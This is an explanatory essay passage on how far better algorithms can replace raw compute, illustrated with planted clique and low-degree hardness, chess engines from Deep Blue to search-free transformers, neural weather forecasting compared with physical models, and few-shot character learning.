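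The post's claim that a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe applies to trying every route. In 2006, researchers exploited the problem's structure to find a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard, but this only means that some maps are difficult. A better example of a task limited by compute would be a problem that seems hard for typical inputs, even though the data almost certainly determine the answer.

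Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová (2022), in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness*, separate the question of whether the answer can be recovered from the data at all from the question of whether a fast algorithm can recover it. A problem has a statistical-computational gap when the data suffice but no fast algorithm can recover the answer. The noisy parity problem from the last section probably has such a gap, but the best-known example involves networks.

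### A group hidden in a network

Suppose a social network has *n* members, and a coin toss decides for each pair whether they are friends. Someone then picks *k* members at random and makes them all friends with each other. The task is to find this group from the list of friendships alone. Computer scientists call this the planted clique problem, because a clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to each other.

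A Bayesian gives every set of *k* members the same prior probability. Any set that contains two people who aren't friends is ruled out, and the network is equally likely under each of the others. The posterior is therefore spread evenly over the cliques of size *k*, and the data determine the answer if there is only one.

Cliques also arise by chance. Without a hidden group, the expected number of size *k* is

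$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$

because all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 coin tosses within the set have to come up "friends". The largest accidental clique has about 2 log₂ *n* members, which is 40 in a network of a million. That formula becomes accurate only for enormous networks, and in a network of a million the largest is actually about 33. So a hidden group of 40 stands out clearly in principle. The expected number of accidental cliques that size is about 10^-43. A likelier source of confusion is an outsider who happens to be friends with 39 of the 40, and the chance of that is about one in 27,000.

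A brute-force search for the group would have to check about 10^192 sets of 40 people. A program can check far fewer by looking for only 20 of the members. An outsider has about a one-in-a-million chance of being friends with all 20, so the 20 members' common friends are the rest of the group and perhaps one other person. If the program also drops a set as soon as two people in it aren't friends, it has about 10^44 sets of 20 to go through. At 10^15 sets a second, this takes about 10^22 years.

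Larger groups are easier to find. A typical person has about 500,000 friends, give or take 500. Belonging to a hidden group of 10,000 adds about 5,000 more, so the group can be found by picking the people with the most friends. This doesn't work for a group of 1,000, because membership adds only about 500 friends and well over 100,000 outsiders have that many extra by chance.

The spectral method can find groups of about this size by combining weak evidence from the whole network. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if *i* and *j* are friends and −1 if they aren't. The program gives everyone a random score $x_i$ and then repeats the update

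$x_i \leftarrow \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, x_j$

and rescales the scores after each round. Since members of the group are all friends, similar scores within it reinforce each other, growing by a factor of about *k* per round. Chance patterns among the other friendships grow by at most about 2√*n*, or 2,000, per round. A group well above that size soon dominates the scores, and a closer analysis shows that it leaves a clear trace from about √*n*, or 1,000. The program can then find the group among the people with the most extreme scores.

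Some guessing helps when the group has fewer than √*n* members. In 1998, Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov showed that a program can guess a few members and search only among their common friends. Each correct guess halves the number of people left to search but leaves only one fewer member to find. The table shows roughly how much computing this takes in a network of a million people, assuming 50 rounds of scoring per guess, one operation per pair of people and 10^15 operations per second.

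| Hidden group | Members to guess | Guesses needed on average | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | none | under a second |
| 500 | 2 | 2 million | 2 hours |
| 250 | 4 | 4 × 10^12 | 25 years |
| 125 | 6 | 9 × 10^18 | 3.5 million years |
| 40 | 10 | 10^31 | 10^16 years |

Halving the group's size from 1,000 to 500 multiplies the time needed to find it by about 130,000, and each of the next two halvings multiplies the time by the same factor again. A much faster computer could therefore find slightly smaller groups, but nobody knows how to find groups of close to 40.

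### Ruling out many methods at once

Nobody has proved that there is no fast method for finding small hidden groups. If P equalled NP, a fast method would exist, because finding the largest clique would be easy. But *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) explains that researchers can't prove the problem hard even by assuming that P ≠ NP. That assumption is about the hardest networks, and the networks in this problem are random. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the hardness as something researchers believe.

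Besides decades of failed attempts, *The Franz-Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics* (Bandeira, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of evidence for the belief that these problems have no fast method. Researchers can show that a fast method for one problem would solve another that also seems hard, prove that a whole family of methods fails, or look for barriers in the posterior that trap methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo. These barriers are weak evidence by themselves. Maleki and colleagues note that the usual formulation of planted clique has them even for groups that other methods find quickly.

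Wein's survey covers a family of methods called low-degree polynomials. It considers the slightly different task of detecting whether a network has a hidden group at all. Anyone who could find the group could also detect it, so if detecting a group is hard, finding it is too.

The approach treats a method as a formula. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if *i* and *j* are friends and 0 if they aren't. Adding up the $Y_{ij}$ over all pairs counts the friendships. Adding up $Y_{ij}Y_{jk}Y_{ik}$ over all sets of three people counts the triangles, since the product is 1 only if all three are friends. The degree of the formula is the largest number of *Y*s multiplied together, so it is 1 for friendships and 3 for triangles. A formula succeeds if a hidden group changes its average value by much more than the value varies by chance.

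It is slightly better to count a friendship as +1 and its absence as −1, which doesn't change the degree. Each product then averages zero in a random network but is always 1 inside the hidden group. For a pattern that involves *v* people, there are about $k^v$ arrangements inside the group, while the random fluctuation over the whole network is about $n^{v/2}$. Apart from a constant that depends on the pattern, the ratio is

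$\left(\dfrac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{v}$

The √*n* threshold arises because larger patterns give a clearer signal when the hidden group has more than √*n* members and a fainter one when it has fewer. The table shows by how many standard deviations a hidden group shifts three of these counts in a network of a million.

| Pattern | Degree | Group of 40 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
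| Pairs | 1 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 71 |
| Triangles | 3 | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 408 |
| Sets of four, all friends | 6 | 0.0000004 | 0.2 | 2,040 |

A formula can also add up many different patterns with any weights, so researchers have to rule out every combination. For planted clique, they have shown that every formula of degree up to about (log *n*)^2 fails if *k* grows as a power of *n* with an exponent below ½. If the exponent is above ½, counting friendships is enough to detect the group.

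To get from formulas to running times, Wein relies on the rule of thumb that formulas of degree about log *n* can do whatever fast algorithms can. The main reason to believe it is that these formulas can imitate many of the best fast algorithms. For example, each round of the spectral method multiplies the scores by *Y* once more, and about log *n* rounds are usually enough, so we can write the result as a formula of that degree. The rule has also given the right answer, or at least one that nobody has beaten, for dozens of problems in the survey.

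The proofs also have a technical weakness. They show that the presence of a group doesn't shift a formula's average enough compared with its variation. This doesn't strictly rule out a formula whose value is nearly always above some cutoff when there is a group and below it when there isn't, because rare extreme values could inflate its variation.

### When more data replace compute

A gap also appears in sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a small set of quantities that vary together. Suppose a biologist measures *n* genetic markers in *N* people, and *k* of the markers share a hidden influence. Along the direction that combines those *k* markers, the data have variance 1 + β, and in every other direction they have variance 1. The difficulty depends on

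$\lambda = \beta\sqrt{N/n}$

If λ is above 1, the spectral method quickly detects the influence, however many markers share it. If λ is below 1, Wein gives the best known running time as roughly $e^{k^2/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With a million markers, a million people and β = 0.5, λ is 0.5. If a thousand markers share the influence, the exponent is 1 and detection is easy, but if 10,000 share it, the exponent is 100 and detection takes about 10^43 steps. The data still suffice, because exhaustive search could detect the influence in principle.

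With data from more than four million people, λ would rise above 1 and the usual methods would work on a home computer, given enough time to read the data. So the same task can need an astronomical amount of compute with one dataset and very little with a dataset about four times larger. Anyone who says the task inherently needs high compute has to specify how much data the learner gets.

Some hidden structure can be found quickly as soon as the data suffice. *Notes on Computational-to-Statistical Gaps* (Bandeira, Perry and Wein, 2018) considers a network of *n* people divided into two equal communities, where two people are friends with probability *a*/*n* if they belong to the same community and *b*/*n* if they don't. Within a few links of any person, the network looks like a tree, so belief propagation works well despite the loops in the network as a whole. Mathematicians have proved that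 a fast method can do better than guessing whenever (*a* − *b*)^2 is greater than 2(*a* + *b*), and that no method can below this limit. With five or more equal communities, however, there again seems to be a range in which only slow methods work.

### Barriers that other methods have beaten

Several problems that seemed to have no fast method were solved by one outside the family that researchers had ruled out. One of these problems resembles the hidden parity problem. A program receives equations such as $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1$, each with three randomly chosen unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It must decide whether the right-hand sides are random or come from a hidden solution. With $n$ unknowns, low-degree formulas fail if there are far fewer than $n^{3/2}$ equations. For 10,000 unknowns, $n^{3/2}$ is a million, but Gaussian elimination needs only about 20,000 equations and takes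 about $10^{12}$ steps.

Another algorithm, published in 1982 by Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, finds short vectors in a grid of points with many dimensions. It can find a list of *n* numbers, each 1 or −1, in a random *d*-dimensional space that contains it. Low-degree formulas need *d* to be well below √*n*, but this algorithm works for any *d* up to *n* − 1. For a list of 10,000 numbers, the limit predicted from low-degree formulas is about 100 dimensions, but the algorithm works in up to 9,999.

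Both algorithms fail if the data contain a little noise, so many researchers don't regard them as serious counterexamples. But planted clique also has no noise, in the sense that every two people in the hidden group are friends. Wein passes on a warning that a similarly fragile algorithm might therefore exist for planted clique.

The statistical query model, which the last section used for parity, can also make wrong predictions when the data are noisy. In this model, a learner can only ask for slightly inaccurate averages. Maleki and colleagues describe the task of finding a pattern of *p* numbers in noisy four-dimensional tables. The model predicts that a fast method needs at least about $p^3$ tables, but spectral methods need only about $p^2$. With *p* = 100, that is about 10,000 tables instead of the predicted minimum of about a million.

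Belief propagation can also succeed where low-degree formulas fail. Suppose a label passes down a family tree, with a chance of error at each step, and we see only the youngest generation's labels. Belief propagation quickly finds the exact posterior for the label at the top, as it does on any tree, but low-degree formulas fail unless the error rate is low enough.

Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that the low-degree prediction holds for sufficiently symmetric problems with some noise added. According to Wein, a 2025 paper refuted the conjecture with a problem built from an error-correcting code. Researchers haven't yet agreed on a replacement.

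These cases make the low-degree evidence weaker than a proof that assumes P ≠ NP. It is still good evidence that planted clique is hard, since the prediction agrees with decades of failed attempts to find a fast method. It is weaker evidence for a new problem that may have algebraic or tree-like structure.

### Random networks and real ones

Wein says that planted clique has no strong practical motivation and serves mainly to test mathematical tools. Sparse principal component analysis is closer to practical problems. In cryptography, people can choose the random distribution, and some proposed encryption schemes rely on hidden structures of this kind.

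For other applications, Wein argues that if an idealised problem is hard, the real one is presumably harder, so it makes sense to collect more data or change the task. This seems doubtful as a general rule, because real data, though messier, also contain clues that the idealised problem leaves out. For example, forty people who form a secret group in a real network may live in the same town or have joined in the same week. Either clue could reduce a million candidates to a few thousand, making the group much easier to find. Maleki and colleagues list the effect of such additional structure as an open problem.

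Gaps also tend to disappear when the number of unknowns stays fixed as data accumulate. In the hidden-group problem, by contrast, each new member of the network adds an unknown. Estimating the constants in a known law of gravity involves few unknowns, and Einstein could calculate his theory's effect on Mercury's orbit by hand. Testing the result took decades of precise astronomical measurements. Coming up with the theory was a different kind of search, over possible laws, and nobody has a good model of how hard that is.

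## Chess and weather: how far better methods replaced raw computing

People once regarded chess and weather forecasting as tasks for the largest computers available. Both have decades of records, so we can compare how much computing older and newer methods need for a similar result.

### How a chess program searches

A program with unlimited time could play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. It would score each final position as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then work backwards. If *s*′ stands for the positions that one move from *s* can lead to, the value of *s* is

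$V(s) = \begin{cases}\max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the program is to move}\\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$

This method is called minimax. It resembles Bellman's method for planning, with an opponent in place of chance. Real games are far too long for it, so programs stop after a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and estimate the value of the position reached. They do this with an evaluation function, which adds up factors such as the pieces each side has left and the safety of the kings.

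With *b* legal moves in each position, a search to depth *d* reaches *b*^*d* positions. In chess, *b* averages about 35. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of these positions without changing the result. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves the game level, and it now considers move B. If the first reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing, B is worse than A whatever the other 34 replies lead to, so the program can reject B without examining them.

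In the best case, the program has to consider every move for one side but only one reply for the other, so the number of positions falls from *b*^*d* to roughly *b*^(*d*/2), or about twice that if *d* is even. The table shows how long this takes at 200 million positions per second.

| Depth in plies | Every line of play | Alpha-beta at best |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| 12 | 500 years | 18 seconds |
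| 16 | 800 million years | 6 hours |

The best case requires the program to look at the best move first in every position, which it can't know in advance. If it looks at the worst moves first, it saves nothing. But a rough guess at the order still gives much of the saving, for example by trying captures first or starting with the move that a shallower search preferred. *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1995) reports that real chess programs get close to perfect ordering. In another use of dynamic programming, programs also store the positions they have evaluated, because the same moves in a different order often lead to the same position.

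Alpha-beta pruning doubles the depth a program can reach, but the computation required still grows exponentially with depth. Each extra ply multiplies it by about six on average.

### Deep Blue and later programs

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the machine as having 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips built only for chess. In match searches longer than a minute, it averaged 126 million positions per second. A three-minute search followed every line of play, except those that alpha-beta pruning can safely skip, to an average depth of 12.2 plies.

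Deep Blue, the usual example of brute force, didn't check every possibility. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimates that alpha-beta pruning made it up to 40 billion times faster. Quiescence search continues past the normal depth until there are no more captures, so that the program doesn't evaluate a position halfway through an exchange of pieces. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this helped as much as searching four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

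An earlier version of Deep Blue had also lost to Kasparov the year before, despite its speed. Its builders then more than doubled the number of chips. But they judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Hsu thought a redesigned chip might allow a desktop computer to beat the world champion.

Better software turned out to be sufficient. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how well Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, plays when it can examine only as many positions as an old computer could. The measure is the Elo rating, in which a player rated *D* points above an opponent expects to score

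$\dfrac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$

points per game, or 0.76 for a lead of 200. Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary PC of 1994. A more careful repeat of the experiment, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), moved the date to 1997. The PC programs of the time reached that level only in about 2006. These are some of its results:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
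|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's rating was about 2860, which Stockfish reaches by examining roughly 90,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined over 20 billion in three minutes, so Stockfish needs roughly 250,000 times fewer. Even hardware from before 1997 may have been enough to run Stockfish at this level. Hippke lists a 386 from 1989 at 1,000 positions per second, which would take a minute and a half to examine 90,000.

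These comparisons are rough. Ratings from games between computers aren't quite on the same scale as human ratings, and six games are too few to measure Deep Blue's strength precisely. An old PC also might not have had enough memory. Hippke estimated the lower ratings by having Stockfish play slower copies of itself, which tends to exaggerate differences in strength. That error would make the program look weaker on old machines than it is.

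Much of the saving comes from skipping moves that look unpromising. One method lets the opponent move twice in a row, and the program stops searching that line if its own position is still good. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this method sometimes discards the right move, but the time it saves lets the program search the remaining lines much deeper. Campbell and colleagues left it out of Deep Blue because they had too little evidence that it was safe.

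### Software against hardware

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for experiments to measure how much of the progress in computer chess came from better software and how much from faster computers. From Hippke's graphs, he concluded that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have made the same amount of compute far more than 1,000 times cheaper. By this measure, hardware contributed several times more than software.

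How important software looks depends on the standard of play, as Christiano pointed out. An old program would need so much compute to play at the level of 2015 that software looks far more important. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), another of Hippke's posts, reports that Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so Hippke could conclude only that the gap was very large. Comparing two versions of Stockfish worked better. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while a good home computer had become about eight times faster. Hippke attributes 50–70% of the improvement in playing strength to software. All these games were very fast, and slower ones might give a different split between software and hardware.

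Christiano's figure of 50 also leaves out the compute used to develop the software. Programmers test a small change by having the program play itself thousands of times, which was impractical in 1995, so some of the improvement in software came from earlier computing. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly because it came before Stockfish's neural networks, whose training would have added to the uncounted compute. But nobody has spent decades improving modern programs for 1995 computers, so the best possible saving could be larger than 50.

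The reduction in computing would also be larger if measured from Deep Blue, which used computing much less efficiently than the PC programs of its time. But none of these experiments gives a lower bound on the computing needed to play chess well, and the proof that chess takes exponential time applies only when the board can grow without limit.

### Training in place of search

A neural network can learn to recognise good moves, which reduces the need to search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself and learns from the moves a search recommends. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of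 the search, until no search was left. At that rate, replacing a search of 512 positions takes about 200 times as much training compute.

Jones had expected compute to improve play much more when used for search than for training, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a player has to search again on every move and trains only once. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes other experiments, on Connect Four and Pentago, in which playing strength also grew steadily with training compute.

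In Jones's experiments, compute still grew exponentially with board size even with training. The training compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. A nine-by-nine board took about 10^17 FLOP, or under three hours on one gaming graphics card. If the trend continued to a 19-by-19 board, perfect play would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimate for training GPT-4. That is a long extrapolation from boards of three to nine rows, and strong play would take less compute than perfect play.

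In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which gave 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, it evaluates each legal move and picks the best. This is amortised inference applied to planning. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data, so memorisation isn't enough.

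On the website Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2713. With that difference, Stockfish would be expected to score about 92% against the network. Producing the training examples had also taken the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of computing on a single processor.

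Playing without search doesn't necessarily mean doing less arithmetic. This network uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per move. Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds for each of about 30 legal moves, runs for about 1.5 seconds on one processor core and probably does fewer operations. The network has the advantage that a graphics card can do most of its arithmetic in parallel.

The network in Monroe and Chalmers's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) plays slightly better than that of Ruoss and colleagues, with about 30 times fewer operations per move. Part of the improvement comes from a better way of describing where squares lie in relation to each other. In most images, nearby points matter most, but in chess a bishop can attack a square on the other side of the board. In a small version of the network, a description that could account for such long-range attacks gave a slightly larger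 improvement in move prediction than doubling the network's size would have.

The network also correctly evaluates some positions that a very large search gets wrong. In one game, the player who was behind could draw by building a fortress, a defence the opponent can't break through. The network found the only move that draws and put the probability of a draw at 76%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as winning for the opponent.

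The training data came from 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself, searching about 600 positions for each move. At about 200 positions per game, that is at most 6 × 10^13 evaluations, or very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the new network on some of these positions took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. On this estimate, generating the data took several hundred times as much compute as training on it.

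The strongest chess programs still search. Ruoss and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, gained 566 rating points when it searched 400 positions instead of playing its network's preferred move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network as grandmaster level without search, but the paper's own tests were chess puzzles and five games against one strong amateur. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. Beating every human now takes very little compute, but more compute still helps in games between the best programs.

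### Why simulating the weather is expensive

A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The computer uses the laws of physics to work out how the boxes affect each other over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. It can represent anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud, only as an estimated average.

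Smaller boxes give more detail but need much more computing. Halving the distance between grid points in both horizontal directions gives four times as many columns of boxes. The time steps also have to be about half as long, because otherwise wind and waves would cross several boxes in one step and the calculation would lose accuracy or break down. Together, these changes require eight times as much computing, or 16 times if the boxes are also half as high.

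The main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many meteorologists regard as the best in the world, has grid points about 9 kilometres apart. Reducing the spacing to one kilometre, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly, would take 700 to 6,500 times as much compute. The compute needed grows much more slowly than in chess, where it grows exponentially. Ten doublings of computer speed would cover the lower figure, so faster hardware has steadily improved forecasts.

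### Forecasting as Bayesian inference

A forecasting centre has to estimate the current weather before it can simulate tomorrow's. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only part of the atmosphere, and their readings contain errors. Data assimilation combines these readings with the previous forecast. It is a form of Bayesian inference in which the previous forecast for the present moment is the prior and the readings are the evidence.

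Suppose the last forecast gave 15°C for a place, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there shows 18°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If both errors follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule weights each value by 1 divided by its squared error. The forecast gets a weight of ¼ and the thermometer a weight of 1, so the posterior mean is 17.4°C. Its typical error is 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either source.

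For the whole atmosphere, the unknown *x* is a list of many millions of numbers. A standard method called 4D-Var looks for the *x* that minimises

$J(x) = \tfrac12 (x-x_b)^{T}B^{-1}(x-x_b) + \tfrac12\sum_t \big(y_t-H_t(x)\big)^{T}R_t^{-1}\big(y_t-H_t(x)\big)$

The first term measures how far *x* is from the previous forecast, $x_b$. The second measures how far *x* is from matching the observations $y_t$, which were made at different times over several hours. To compute $H_t(x)$, the program runs the simulation from *x* to time *t* and works out what each instrument would have measured. The matrices *B* and *R* describe the typical errors of the forecast and the instruments. If those errors follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, the *x* with the smallest *J* is the most probable state of the atmosphere.

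Even this method requires shortcuts. If *x* has 235 million numbers, *B* has about 5 × 10^16 entries, which would take up over 200 million gigabytes, so forecasters never write it out in full. They assume, for example, that errors in distant places are mostly unrelated. The method also finds only one state, not the whole posterior, so centres represent the uncertainty by running an ensemble of several dozen forecasts from slightly different starting points. Small errors at the start grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic.

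Weather forecasting thus supports the first premise of the optimistic argument and part of the second. Approximate Bayesian inference works on an enormous problem because physics and local structure make the problem manageable, but the usual method still needs a supercomputer.

### Forecasts from neural networks

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, replaces the physical simulation in a weather forecast. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps give a ten-day forecast. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physical forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead.

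GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, whereas a physics-based forecast requires a supercomputer. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 such chips, enough chip time to make about 1.3 million forecasts.

GraphCast learned by minimising the average squared error of its predictions. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error shows a weak storm in both places, which won't happen. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, avoids this by drawing samples. It gradually turns random noise into one possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead. Different noise gives a different forecast, and many forecasts together form an ensemble.

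In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) compared GenCast, a machine-learning model, with ECMWF's physical ensemble and found GenCast better on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. GenCast takes eight minutes on one chip to produce a 15-day forecast, and the forecasts in an ensemble can run in parallel. Training took about five days on 32 chips.

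ECMWF has run its own network, AIFS, operationally since February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. ECMWF reports that AIFS improves on its physical model by up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. According to an earlier description, AIFS takes about a week to train on 64 data-centre graphics cards and two and a half minutes to produce a ten-day forecast on one card. From these figures, training appears to use roughly as much energy as a few hundred physical forecasts. Each run of ECMWF's ensemble produces 51 forecasts, so AIFS would save as much energy as its training used after a handful of runs.

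Some of the reduction in compute comes from a coarser grid. AIFS has grid points about 30 kilometres apart, and a physical model with that spacing would need about 40 times less compute than one with 9-kilometre spacing. The coarser physical model would also be less accurate than the finer one, whereas AIFS is often more accurate than the finer model, though it provides less local detail.

NOAA, the US weather agency, followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast. NOAA reports that a 16-day forecast from this model uses 0.3% of the computing its physical model needs. The first version predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the physical model, but predicts the cyclones' strength less well. NOAA also combines physical and AI forecasts in a single ensemble, which it says outperforms either kind alone. Both agencies introduced the new models alongside the old ones.

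### What the networks learn from

GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction, or reanalysis, of the world's weather since 1940. ECMWF produced it by running data assimilation over the whole period, using one version of its physical model to fill the gaps between measurements. The networks' forecasts take little computing themselves, but they therefore depend on a large amount of earlier simulation, much as the chess networks depend on earlier search. Only a small part of that simulation should be counted toward each network, because ECMWF made ERA5 for climate research and other purposes, and any number of networks can learn from it.

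The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's judgements and ended up weaker than Stockfish, but the weather networks often predict better than the physical model that helped produce their data. They can do this because a reanalysis of Tuesday's weather includes Tuesday's measurements. A network trained to predict Tuesday's weather from Monday's therefore learns what actually happened, and can correct errors that the physical model makes repeatedly.

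The networks also need a starting point for each new forecast, which normally comes from data assimilation with the physical model. Researchers are trying to replace this step too. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, which goes directly from measurements to a forecast and does about as well as NOAA's physical model on many metrics. But it uses a much coarser grid, and its training also relied on ERA5.

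### Record-breaking weather

A network trained on past weather may do badly on unprecedented weather, while the laws of physics still hold at temperatures nobody has measured before. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) examined heat, cold and wind more extreme than any in the training period. They compared ECMWF's physical forecast with those of three networks: Pangu-Weather, FuXi and GraphCast, the last in more than one version. The physical model had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by more.

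People need warnings most for such events, but an average over all days hardly reflects them. A network can therefore beat another model on 90% of measures and still forecast a historic heatwave less accurately.

One possible reply is that these networks were trained to minimise squared error, which pulls uncertain forecasts towards the middle. GenCast avoids this, and Price and colleagues found that it predicted extreme heat, cold and wind better than the physical ensemble. But they defined extremes as the rarest values in the historical climate, many of which have occurred before, so their result doesn't settle how well GenCast predicts new records.

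In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest tropical cyclones, categories 3 to 5, from the training data of the FourCastNet weather network. The network then failed to predict category 5 storms, forecasting weaker ones instead. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the network could still predict them there to some extent, because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A network may therefore be able to predict record weather for one region if comparable weather has occurred in another, but a storm stronger than any in its training data remains a problem.

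More training data from physical simulations of unprecedented weather might help, but producing them would again take a lot of compute. Nobody has proved that accurate forecasts need a supercomputer, and a single chip can now forecast ordinary weather once data assimilation is done. But a centre that shut down its physical model today would lose the usual starting point for its single-chip forecasts, as well as the physical model's more accurate forecasts of record-breaking weather.

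## Learning from few examples or from scale

The networks that learned to play chess and forecast weather needed millions of examples, but a person who sees an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting. A Bayesian would say that the person's prior already puts most of the probability on sensible hypotheses, so a little evidence is enough to pick out the right one. Researchers who could write down such a prior might avoid much of the compute that training now takes.

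### One look at a new letter

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested learning from few examples in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty people drew each character online. Their method, Bayesian program learning, treats a character as a short program for moving a pen. The program specifies the number of strokes, the small movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins relative to earlier ones, such as at the end of the first stroke or partway along it.

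If ψ is the program, θ is one person's drawing and *I* is the resulting image, the model gives them the joint probability

$P(\psi,\theta,I) = P(\psi)\,P(\theta|\psi)\,P(I|\theta)$

The first factor is the prior, which favours common movements and arrangements. The second accounts for shaky hands and different sizes of writing, and the third accounts for how a pen's path turns into black and white pixels.

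Recognising a character means working backwards from the image to the program. There are too many possible pen movements to list, so the computer first thins the lines to a skeleton. It traces random routes along the skeleton to propose ways of drawing the character, adjusts the most promising ones, and keeps the best five. It can then estimate how likely the same program would be to produce a second image.

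In the main test, people and machines saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character, drawn by another person, among 20 from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Ordinary image-recognition network | 13.5% |
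| Bayesian program learning without learned knowledge of how characters vary | 11.0% |
| Bayesian program learning without division into parts | 14.0% |

The method could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who tried to tell its drawings apart from people's were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Before it saw the single example, the method had already learned from about 19,000 drawings of characters in 30 other alphabets, including recordings of how the pen moved. The three researchers had also built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, and the possible ways of joining them. They acknowledged that the model still lacked knowledge people have about symmetry, parallel lines and optional parts, such as the bar through a 7.

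"The Omniglot challenge: a 3-year progress report" (2019) gives an error rate of 1.5% for a neural network with a larger, artificially expanded training set. Networks that learned only from the original 30 alphabets still did much worse than the Bayesian method. So the prior did replace training data, but only for handwriting, and people who understood handwriting had to write it.

### Why a short description is a probable one

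Solving the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, requires a more general prior. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every object shifts one cell to the right. In another, a large object shrinks and takes the colour of some scattered dots.

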